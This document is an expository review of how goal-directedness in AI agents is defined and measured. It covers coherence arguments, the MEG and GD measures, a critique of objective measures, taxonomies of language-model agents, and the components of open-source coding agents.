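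People are his counterexample to the claim that a goal-directed agent must have an explicit goal. Many people are goal-directed, but their brains contain no written goal that they consult to choose each action. Trained networks raise a similar problem, since researchers have found plans inside a network whose designers never gave it a search program. The structural test is hard to apply to anything other than a program with a variable named "goal".

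Adam Shimi (2020), in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, compared Shah's idea with an older distinction from psychology. A standard textbook on reinforcement learning describes behaviour as goal-directed if it is controlled by knowledge of the value of goals and the results of actions, and as habitual if a stimulus triggers it more or less automatically. The textbook matches habits with model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model and uses it to predict results. In its example, a rat in a maze can learn either a map of the maze or just a value for each turn. Shimi thought Shah's minimax player closely resembled the rat with the map, and the table player the rat with the values.

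Psychologists test whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual by changing the value of the outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers no food, it presses less if its behavior is goal-directed but keeps pressing if it is habitual. A Q-learning taxi would fail this test. If nobody wants to go to the airport any more, it keeps driving there until its stored values fall, just as it kept heading for the closed bridge. A planning taxi stops as soon as someone deletes the goal.

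Shimi also saw a difference between the two ideas. Habits usually suit the environment in which the animal learned them. Shah's examples of agents without goals include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that follows actions picked at random in advance, neither of which suits any environment.

In reply, Shah accepted that model-based learners are typically goal-directed but argued that model-free learners can be too. He mentioned OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, model-free systems that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II and seemed fairly goal-directed. He also described a program that solves mazes by following the wall on its right. It has no model, but it gets out of any maze whose walls are all connected, and he considered it at least somewhat goal-directed. Shah thinks that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between it and habit.

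### Goals as predictions

The behavioural view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The same test applies to a brain, a search program or a lookup table.

On this view, the test is whether the prediction holds up in new situations. The maze solver does well until it is in a maze with a free-standing block of walls. If its hand is on that block, it circles forever, although an observer who thought it wanted to get out would expect it to try something else. A thermostat also seems to want a warm room until someone puts a lamp next to its sensor. It then leaves the heater off while the room gets cold. An observer could predict this from the rule that it switches the heater on when the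 sensor reads below the setting, but not from the idea that it wants the room to be warm.

Shah's change of rules combines two tests. One changes the situation but keeps the goal, for example by blocking a square of the tic-tac-toe board, and the other changes the goal itself. His minimax player passes both because it reads the rules before each game. If a programmer had hard-coded the winning condition instead, the player would still be pursuing a goal, but it would lose because it would keep trying to get three in a row after the rules changed.

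The table applies both tests to a taxi that is taking a passenger to the airport.

| Design | Selects actions by a stored goal? | A road on the route closes | The passenger changes the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | No | Keeps turning towards the closed road | Needs new rules |
| Model-based reflex | No | Can record the closure but needs a rule for it | Needs new rules |
| Goal-based | Yes | Finds another route | Finds a route to the new destination |
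| Utility-based | Yes, by a utility function | Finds the best remaining route | Needs only new utilities |
| Q-learning | No, by learned values | Changes route after several wasted trips | Has to learn new values |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Yes, but without predicting results | May keep turning towards the closed road | Works if the destination is like those in training |

The two views agree about the first four rows because, among those designs, the ones that store a goal or a utility function are also the ones that adapt. They disagree about the last two. The goal-conditioned policy responds immediately to a new destination, but it can fail as badly as a reflex agent when a road closes. The Q-learning taxi stores no goal, yet an observer who checks its route once a month will find that it always settles on a good one.

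Learning complicates the behavioural test because the answer depends on how long the observer watches. If a reflex taxi learns new rules, any goal will predict its behaviour badly over an afternoon, but a goal might predict it quite well over a year. Shah makes the related point that modelling evolution as optimising for reproduction gives rough predictions, but knowing the mechanism also lets biologists predict how quickly a species can change.

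He concludes from cases like this that attributing a goal to a system may only show that the observer has no better way to predict it. Someone who knows that OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself can predict that it will handle certain unfamiliar tricks badly, which does not follow from "it wants to win". If goals are only a default explanation for things we do not understand, we should trust that explanation less in extreme situations. But if a goal predicts a system's behaviour precisely in one new situation after another, it reflects something about the system.

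### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah argued that expected utility maximisation is an empty definition of goal-directed behaviour, because every policy maximises some utility function. The definition would make the behavioural view exact, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem seems to support it by showing that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it had a utility function.

His construction is short. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and a an action. Then define

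U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that twitches on each of ten steps scores 10 under U, and a robot that does anything else scores less, so the twitching robot maximises U perfectly. The same argument applies to the agent that prefers the letter "A" and to the table player.

The formula needs a small change to make the utility 0 from the first step at which the robot doesn't twitch. Otherwise, twitching at every step may not be the best policy. Suppose twitching at the fifth step would shake the robot off a table and break it, for a total of 5, but keeping still at that step would save it and let it twitch five more times, for a total of 9. With the change, keeping still would leave the robot with 4.

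AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that coherence arguments do not rule out any behaviour, including behaviour without goals. It concludes that being able to describe an agent as maximising expected utility tells us nothing about whether it has a goal.

Such a description has no predictive value, because constructing U this way requires already knowing what the agent does after every history. For an arbitrary policy, U is just the lookup table with ones and zeros in place of actions. For a utility-based agent, by contrast, someone has to write a utility function that fits in memory and is useful for choosing actions nobody has worked out yet.

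### Which utilities count

Most replies to Shah limit what a utility function may refer to. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a deterministic world in which only the state at some final time has value. Suppose a taxi can reach either the airport or the harbour by noon from each of two stations, and it goes to the airport from the north station but to the harbour from the south station. If a utility function ranks the airport and the harbour differently, one of these choices is not the best available, so this restriction rules out some behaviour.

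A coherence test works only if different paths can lead to the same state. If the final state includes a taxi's history, arriving at the airport from the north and arriving from the south are different states, and a utility function can rank them in any order. The same problem arises for a language model if each state is the whole text so far. Two different texts never become the same text by getting longer, so every way of continuing them is coherent.

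The restriction also disappears if the agent is rewarded along the way. *Coherence of caches and agents* shows that any set of stored values is consistent with some utility function over short-term outcomes. For example, a map might have arbitrary values of 3 at the station, 8 at the bridge and 1 at the airport. A payment of −5 for driving to the bridge and 7 for driving on to the airport makes them all correct, because each value then equals the next payment plus the next value. If the taxi were paid only at the end, the bridge could not be worth 8, because the only place to go from there is worth 1.

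*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right, though the issue is more complicated than he made it seem. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes goal-directed agents as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards such behaviour.

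Another reply appeals to how people train agents. If training rewards a taxi for getting passengers to their destinations, it will weed out one that prefers driving in circles, even though some utility function over histories ranks circles highest. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it comes from the training. Shah argued only that the theorem does not provide such a reason, and he has said that he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

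According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah's argument is technically sound but overlooks an important link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. On the behavioural view, any such link depends on how well a utility function predicts what a system does, which researchers can try to measure.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two ways of predicting a system's decisions, one assuming that the system pursues a given utility function U with some level of competence, and the other assuming that it acts at random.

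To cover every level of competence, they take each average utility that an agent could achieve and find the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision d in situation s, this behaviour has the form

p(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)), summing over all the available decisions d′

The number β measures competence. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best decision becomes almost certain. If there are k available decisions, then

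MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of ln p(d | s) − ln(1/k)

The average is over the system's actual behavior. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed, and a value that accounts for later decisions replaces U in the formula for p.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. Obtaining the cheese has utility 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = ln 2. The average of ln p is then

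0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

| Chance that the mouse heads for the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
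| 0% | 0.69 |

The bottom half of the table may look odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The scores match because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same number leaves MEG unchanged, because a change in β cancels it out. MEG is 0 for any utility function whose value the system's decisions cannot affect. If the system's utility function is unknown, the researcher can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score.

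The researchers tested both versions in a small grid world with a goal in one corner, a cliff, and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed higher because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

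MEG depends only on the policy, so it cannot distinguish Shah's two players while the game's rules stay the same. One mouse might follow two rules, "if the cheese smells stronger on the left, go left" and "if it smells stronger on the right, go right". Another might use a map to predict where each move leads and pick the one that leads to cheese. Both score 0.69. A wall in front of the cheese could reveal the difference, but MEG describes behaviour in the situations the researcher measured, so a new situation requires a new calculation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how a system's behaviour changes when someone alters its environment could help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour.

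The any-behaviour argument applies again if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score. MEG avoids this when the researcher picks variables that exclude the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, because the text consists of the model's actions. Leaving out a variable also has risks, because a system strongly directed towards something nobody measured may score close to 0.

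The score also cannot always separate a goal from a means to it. Suppose a taxi affects whether its passenger catches a flight only through its arrival time. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, if the researcher allows any utility function over each, the taxi must score at least as high for the arrival time as for the flight. A researcher can therefore test for goal-directedness using the arrival time, without waiting for the flight to leave, but the score doesn't show which of the two is the taxi's ultimate goal.

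### Effort relative to ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be half-hearted, or it may be very keen and have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

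GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table compares four mice. Its MEG scores are based on the cheese's true position, and its GD scores are based on how often the mouse gets the cheese.

| Mouse | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|
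| Perfect nose, always follows it | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, follows it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose right 80% of the time, always follows it | 0.19 | 1 |
| Moves at random, with a perfect nose | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could also use MEG to recognise the keen mouse with the poor nose by adding what it smells as a separate variable. The mouse's score would then rise to 0.69, because it always does the best it can with that information. Part of the difference between the measures is that the researcher has to know which variables to include for MEG and what the agent is capable of for GD.

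Everitt and colleagues estimated the capabilities of eight language models by giving them parts of a task on their own. The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as desired.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
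- **Plan and execute.** Work out the two towers and build them, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined task.** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

For the tower of two blocks, the researchers first asked each model to estimate only the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the blocks that seemed tallest. With four blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make 17. If the simulated builder averaged 16.9 and the model 16.5, the model's score would be (16.5 − 15) / (16.9 − 15), or about 0.79.

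No model made full use of its abilities on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On information gathering and the combined task, the top two scored so close to 1, which means full use of their abilities, that the shortfall could have been chance. They did not solve the planning and executing task perfectly, but they still scored very high on it because they carried out plans as well within the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at carrying out a plan on its own but no better than the others at the whole task.

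The models fell short mostly because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built the wrong towers without doing so. The instrument is typically off by a tenth of a block's height, so a single reading of each block would put blocks of 7 and 8 centimetres in the wrong order about 17% of the time. With nine readings of each, this would happen about once in 400 times.

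The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just the tasks. The ranking also largely matched how readily the models rebuilt a fallen tower, except among the Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. Long conversations can also make models perform worse, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main problem.

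These models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's responses. The method also assumes that a short task needs less motivation than a long one. If a model had learned in training to keep its answers brief, it might take too few measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the prompt.

GD is no better than MEG at identifying designs that store a goal. The mouse with two rules scores 1 if it always follows the scent. A thermostat that switches the heater as well as its sensor allows also scores 1, because it can't perform below its ability. The score measures how much of its ability an agent applies to a task, so it is interesting only for agents that could do better than they do.

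### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first raise technical objections to MEG by changing the mouse example in three ways.

In the first case, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that wandering at random then looks the same as searching for cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that MEG is 0 when an agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard answer in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

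That is true, but the objection still fails. If every outcome has the same utility, the formula for p gives each direction a probability of one half whatever β is. MEG is then ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, however the mouse behaves. This is the right answer, because 0 means that the goal predicts no better than chance. All the mice get the same score because none of them is directed towards the missing cheese.

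Their cheese-craving stone cannot move, and they accept that the no-influence result may already cover it. The third example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The result may not apply directly, because the mouse's choice affects its position along the way, and a researcher could draw the causal diagram to reflect this. The formula still gives 0, since both directions lead to the same utility. But a researcher who measured the mouse's position before it reached the hole could find the mouse strongly directed towards the left-hand side of the grid. The choice of variables therefore matters, as MacDermott and colleagues had said.

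Everitt and colleagues' measure has trouble with all three cases, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it could in theory handle cases like these by taking capabilities into account. Neither the mouse nor the stone can do better than chance, so the numerator and denominator are both 0 and the score is undefined.

Their conceptual objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. A researcher could try to tell these goals apart by offering cream cheese or a yellow sponge, but each test leaves finer distinctions untested. With MEG, the researcher can compare only the goals they think to write down.

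Other agents cause a further problem. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one that turns away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Which explanation is right depends on what that mouse expects its rival to do. The causal diagram can then contain a loop, which the standard method does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these loops, but the computation required grows exponentially.

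Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in multi-agent simulations. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of that conclusion when they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. But two researchers who choose the same variables and environment will get the same number, so the score is relative to those choices without being subjective, just as speed is relative to a reference frame. The stronger part of the criticism is that nobody has a rule for choosing the variables.

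### Reading goals from a network

A measure based on a network's internals might avoid some of these choices. In 2024 Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera proposed training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations. Their examples came from models trained with either sparse or dense feedback, and they labelled the sparse-feedback models as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no common pattern for a classifier to find.

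To test a simple version of the problem, they trained as many as 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not directly encode goals, though they admit that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The experiment also compared weights across many networks, whereas the Sokoban studies looked for plans in the activations of one network at a time and changed the agent's route by changing those activations. That is much better evidence about what a particular agent is trying to do, even if the same pattern of activations would mean nothing in another agent.

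A study of mice provides a case that fits neither side of the structural distinction. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in mice and found that it tracked how far along a task the animal was. Rajcic and Søgaard, who cite the study, interpret this to mean that the mice had learned the general structure of the task and did not need to represent a particular goal to reach it. A program built this way would have more than a list of rules, but an inspector would find no goal test in it.

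## How surveys of language-model agents use the five designs

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions in a loop with tools or an environment. Researchers have surveyed these agents many times since 2023. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 surveys of "agentic AI" from 2025 alone as representative examples.

Sixteen works from 2023 to 2026 illustrate the range of ways the five designs are used. Most are surveys, but they include a benchmark study, a course book and a critical essay. Some were chosen because they are prominent or bear directly on the textbook's scheme, and the rest came from three searches of preprints. Two of those searches used the names of the designs, which favours works that list them, so the sample can't show how common such lists are.

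### Works that keep the list

Five of the sixteen surveys describe Russell and Norvig's designs. One of these, *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), reviews agent simulation and also describes the learning element and critic. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) lists all five designs, then classes both reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents as learning agents. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026), a benchmark study, instead describes language-model agents as often goal-based when no learning is involved and as overlapping with learning agents when it is.

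The disagreement is mostly about what counts as learning. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* defines a learning agent as one that can improve its behaviour from experience. An agent built on a language model with fixed weights and no notes will repeat its mistakes, so it isn't a learning agent by this definition, even though the model learned a great deal in training.

The label "goal-based" is also a problem, because a language model that receives its goal as text may not predict the results of its actions. A model that doesn't would be closer to a goal-conditioned policy than to the textbook's planner. Learning can be added to any of the other designs, so an agent may belong both in the learning category and in one of the others.

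De Santana and Cortiz describe each agent in their experiment by its language model, communication protocol and software framework, rather than by the five designs. All of the agents could be labelled "goal-based". The experiment assesses the 36 possible combinations of three models, three protocols and four frameworks on 300 web tasks.

*AI Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) draws largely on material from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It adds a sixth type, hierarchical agents, in which higher-level agents divide a task and assign the parts to lower-level ones. It then treats language-model agents as a separate, new category.

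His review also calls goal-based agents "rule-based", but Russell and Norvig introduced the goal-based taxi as the alternative to one that follows rules. He says that model-based reflex agents evaluate probable outcomes before they act. In their textbook, goal-based agents do this, and model-based reflex agents use their model only to estimate the present. He also repeats AWS's claim that goal-based agents always choose the most efficient path, but a goal by itself cannot rank two routes that both reach it, which is part of what a utility-based agent does.

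Krishnan acknowledges that the types lie on a spectrum and that many practical systems mix them. His own examples show this, since he lists recommendation systems under both model-based and learning agents.

The list also circulates in industry. IBM's online explainer of AI agents, for example, presents the five types to a general business audience.

### Modules instead of designs

Many of the other works divide an agent into modules. An early example is *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) summarises that survey as dividing an agent into brain, perception and action, whose functions include reasoning and planning. The 2023 survey's first reference is the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. At least three other works in the sample also cite the textbook, but those three set out the five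 designs.

Later schemes are similar. The agent in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) first retrieves relevant material from memory. A reasoning module then interprets the situation, and a planning module turns the goal into a series of actions. Donta and colleagues divide the agent into modules for perception, cognition, planning, execution and memory. Chowa and colleagues review 108 papers, and their taxonomy also covers applications, evaluation and human interaction, so it organises the research field more than the parts of an agent.

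A module's name identifies its job but gives little information about how it works. A thermostat that remembers whether it is heating has a memory, and so does a robot that keeps a probability for every room it might be in. Fan and Lan make this complaint about language-model agents, noting that "memory" can mean a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store, the text currently in the prompt, or a library of programs the agent can run. A "planner" may generate text, follow a graph of permitted steps, or hold the agent to a commitment. Russell and Norvig's designs at least separate a model that estimates the present from one that predicts the results of actions.

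*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by five operations: perceiving, keeping state, deciding, acting and adapting to feedback. This definition excludes the textbook's simple reflex agent, which keeps no state. It also treats the goal as part of a particular run, not as a component of the agent. That suits language-model agents, whose goal usually arrives in a user's message, but it means the agent itself lacks the goal that the goal-based design is named for.

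Two other works have a different focus. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats agents as software and covers their lifecycle, from specification to later changes. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) compares agents with systems that only generate content, and states that it does not cover the whole history of AI.

### Histories and cognitive architectures

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, divide the history of agents into three stages: symbolic agents with hand-written rules and logic, agents that learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning, and current agents that use a pretrained language model. These stages describe how people build agents, so a simple reflex agent and a goal-based planner could both belong to the first stage, even though only the planner looks ahead. The second and third stages also overlap,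 because developers train language models with reinforcement learning.

Their formal description of an agent is closer to the textbook. At each step, the agent updates its memory M:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Here O is the new observation, Z is the reasoning the model wrote in the previous step, and E is feedback from its last action. The model then writes new reasoning and uses it to choose an action. The textbook's model-based reflex agent updates its internal state in much the same way.

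The first difference is that the function μ may just retrieve useful passages of text, so M need not be an estimate of the state of the world. The second is that the definition lists states, observations, memory, tools and a policy, but no goal or reward. Any goal the agent has must therefore be in the text that the model receives.

The course book *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three historic types of agent. Engineering gave rise to robotic assistants, cognitive science to agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and research on collective behaviour to swarms of simple agents. This sorts agents by why people study them, so a self-driving car is a robotic assistant whether it follows rules or maximises expected utility.

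For present-day systems, they instead describe five ways of using a language model: a plain question, a question with worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, self-reflection, and reinforcement finetuning. In the first three, the user writes a fixed prompt. In self-reflection, a program outside the model rewrites the prompt based on the results. Reinforcement finetuning also changes the model's weights.

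Van Duijn and colleagues also show that one language model can do three jobs when given different prompts: choosing an action, predicting the next state and scoring a state. These jobs correspond roughly to the textbook's policy, world model and utility function, but they all use the same set of weights.

Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, uses an older division into reactive, deliberative and hybrid agents and the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model. In BDI, beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are outcomes it would like, and intentions are the desires it has committed to achieving. Alenezi matches beliefs to a language-model agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its adopted plans and tool calls.

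A BDI agent decides which goal to pursue and when to give it up, both of which the textbook's goal-based program takes as given. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* explains that a BDI agent keeps an intention until it has achieved it, finds it impossible, or adopts a more important one. This commitment also prevents the kind of endless replanning that kept a robot switching a lamp on and off.

Theodore Sumers and colleagues drew on cognitive science for their 2023 framework, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Their agent has a working memory for the current decision and can have long-term stores for past events, facts and procedures. In each cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them and carries one out. Some actions affect the outside world, and others only retrieve information or write to the agent's own memory. The agent can therefore choose to learn, whereas in the textbook design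 a separate learning element handles learning.

Fan and Lan extend this approach by comparing ten older cognitive architectures with eight families of software for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. The table shows how their review and the other fifteen works sort or divide agents. Some of these works also place language-model agents in relation to the five designs, and the table includes those placements.

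| Work | Main scheme | Language-model agents among the five designs |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* | The five designs | Learning agents |
| de Santana and Cortiz | The five designs | Often goal-based; overlap with learning agents if they learn |
| Krishnan | The five designs and hierarchical agents | A new category outside them |
| *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* | The five designs, then reactive, deliberative, hybrid and BDI | No single place |
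| *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* | The five designs, for simulation | – |
| *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* | Brain, perception and action | – |
| *Beyond Individual Intelligence* | Memory, reasoning and planning modules | – |
| Donta and colleagues | Five modules, with their social effects | – |
| Chowa and colleagues | A taxonomy of methods, abilities and uses | – |
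| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Five operations in a loop | – |
| *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* | Stages of the software lifecycle | – |
| *Generative to Agentic AI* | Contrast with generative AI | – |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Three historical stages, then modules | – |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Three historic types, then five interaction styles | – |
| Alenezi | Reactive, deliberative, hybrid and BDI | – |
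| Fan and Lan | Mechanisms from cognitive architectures | – |

### The dispute over old terms

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe language-model agents in these older terms. In a 2025 survey, Mohamad Abou Ali and Fadi Dornaika call the practice "conceptual retrofitting". They separate symbolic agents, which rely on planning algorithms and explicitly stored state, from neural agents, which rely on generated text and prompts. According to Donta and colleagues, Abou Ali and Dornaika observe that symbolic systems are often preferred in safety-critical settings, while neural systems are better suited to changing environments with plenty of data.

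For example, "the agent updated its beliefs" may mean only that another paragraph was added to a language-model agent's prompt, although the phrase suggests that a program revised a database of facts or a set of probabilities.

Botti argues the opposite, that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. He quotes an IBM article in which agentic AI is the framework and AI agents are its building blocks. The article's example is a smart home, where separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances work together to save energy. Botti replies that this is a multi-agent system, a kind of system researchers have studied for decades.

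He thinks the new name creates a practical problem, because developers who don't recognise the older field will repeat its work. In 1996 an organisation called FIPA began issuing standards for communication between agents, which addressed the same problem that exists among today's many incompatible agent frameworks. But he accepts that language models add an important ability to interpret an unfamiliar instruction and break it into steps, where an older BDI program might have only a fixed library of plans.

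Much of this disagreement goes away if a word like "planning" refers to a task rather than the mechanism that performs it. A search program and a language model can both plan in this sense, and research on how several planners should coordinate may well apply to both. The older terms are misleading when people use them to predict how a system will fail. If a taxi's planner keeps choosing a closed road, for example, someone can look for the wrong entry in its map, but a language model that writes a bad plan may have no such entry.

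Fan and Lan compare old and new systems more strictly. They accept a match only if the two have corresponding state and corresponding steps that act on it, and the new one preserves at least one property of the older mechanism. For example, a program that merely stores a record of its intentions reaches the third of their five grades, because nothing in it automatically makes the agent act on that record. They also conclude that many modern mechanisms came to resemble older ones independently, with no documented inheritance. Botti is therefore right that people have reinvented some older mechanisms, but each resemblance has to be checked separately.

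### What thirteen coding agents contain

Surveys mostly describe agents in general terms, but Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. These programs use a language model to find and fix bugs or write software. The "scaffold", which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, is the ordinary code around the model. It builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps records.

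Rombaut found that the usual labels did not distinguish these agents. All 13 counted as having tools, memory and planning, but they worked in very different ways. Agentless runs a fixed series of stages. By default, it generates 20 possible repairs and picks one by majority vote. Seven others run a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. In Aider, the user chooses which files the model sees. Eleven of the 13 combine several kinds of control, such as a basic loop with an extra cycle for testing and repair.

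Moatless Tools is the agent that most resembles a utility-based design. It can use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. A value function gives each new step a reward between −100 and 100, and the program passes that number back to the steps that led there. The program then explores promising branches more while still trying some neglected ones. The component that takes each step also works unchanged in a simple loop with no search, so a user can move the same agent from one design to another by changing a setting.

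DARS-Agent also searches, but without numerical rewards. At certain points it generates several possible actions and uses a language model to choose among them. To explore another branch, it resets its working environment and repeats every command that led to that branch. If ten branches start after the thirtieth command, it has to run 30 commands to return to each one, or 300 in total.

DARS-Agent tries out actions in a copy of the real environment, so it can run a command and see the result, whereas the textbook's planner uses a world model to predict the result. Running the command is a good substitute for a world model when mistakes can be reversed, but not in tasks like driving a taxi, where a crash can't be undone.

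Some agents build detailed representations of the code they work on. Aider works out which parts of a program refer to which others, then uses PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to choose what to show the model. Prometheus stores similar relationships in a database that its model can query. Both representations describe the current code. They help predict the effect of an edit, but the prediction still has to come from the language model or from running the program.

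Language-model agents also use condition–action rules, mainly in safety checks. Codex CLI uses a second language model to rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks any call that scores above 80. The rule is as simple as the vacuum cleaner's, but checking its condition requires a neural network.

It is harder to tell from the code whether the model's written reasoning guides its actions. Rombaut cites a study by Islem Bouzenia and Michael Pradel, who compared reasoning and actions in three agents. The two mismatched in only 0.5 to 4.8% of steps, and the mismatches were strongly associated with failure. This is some evidence that the reasoning guides the actions, but the two could also match without the reasoning causing the actions.

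Rombaut worked alone, using AI assistants and checking their observations against the code. He left out products whose code he could not inspect. He also did not measure how well any agent performed, so his study describes what these systems contain but cannot show which parts make them better. He cites one experiment on that question, in which telling agents with a minimal scaffold to write more or fewer tests changed their success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points.

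### One coding agent, part by part

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, is one of the seven that run the basic loop. Suppose someone uses it to repair a program that charges for parking. The program subtracts the hour of arrival from the hour of departure, so it calculates a stay of −16 hours for a car that arrives at 22:00 and leaves at 6:00. The user types, "Fix the overnight charges. Keep the change small, and never edit the tests." The agent finds the faulty line, changes it to add 24 whenever the result is negative, runs the tests and reports that they pass.

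| Component | What it does in this task | Design it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turns the current text into the next action | Simple reflex |
| Context | Keeps a record of what the agent has done and seen | Model-based reflex |
| Parking program's files | Hold the current state of the work | None; they are the environment, though they also serve as memory |
| Instructions | Give a task, a preference and a prohibition | Goal-based, utility-based and simple reflex |
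| Tests | Show whether the repair works | Goal-based, or the critic of a learning agent |
| Notes file | Keeps lessons for later sessions | Learning |
| Retraining | Changes the language model's weights | Learning |

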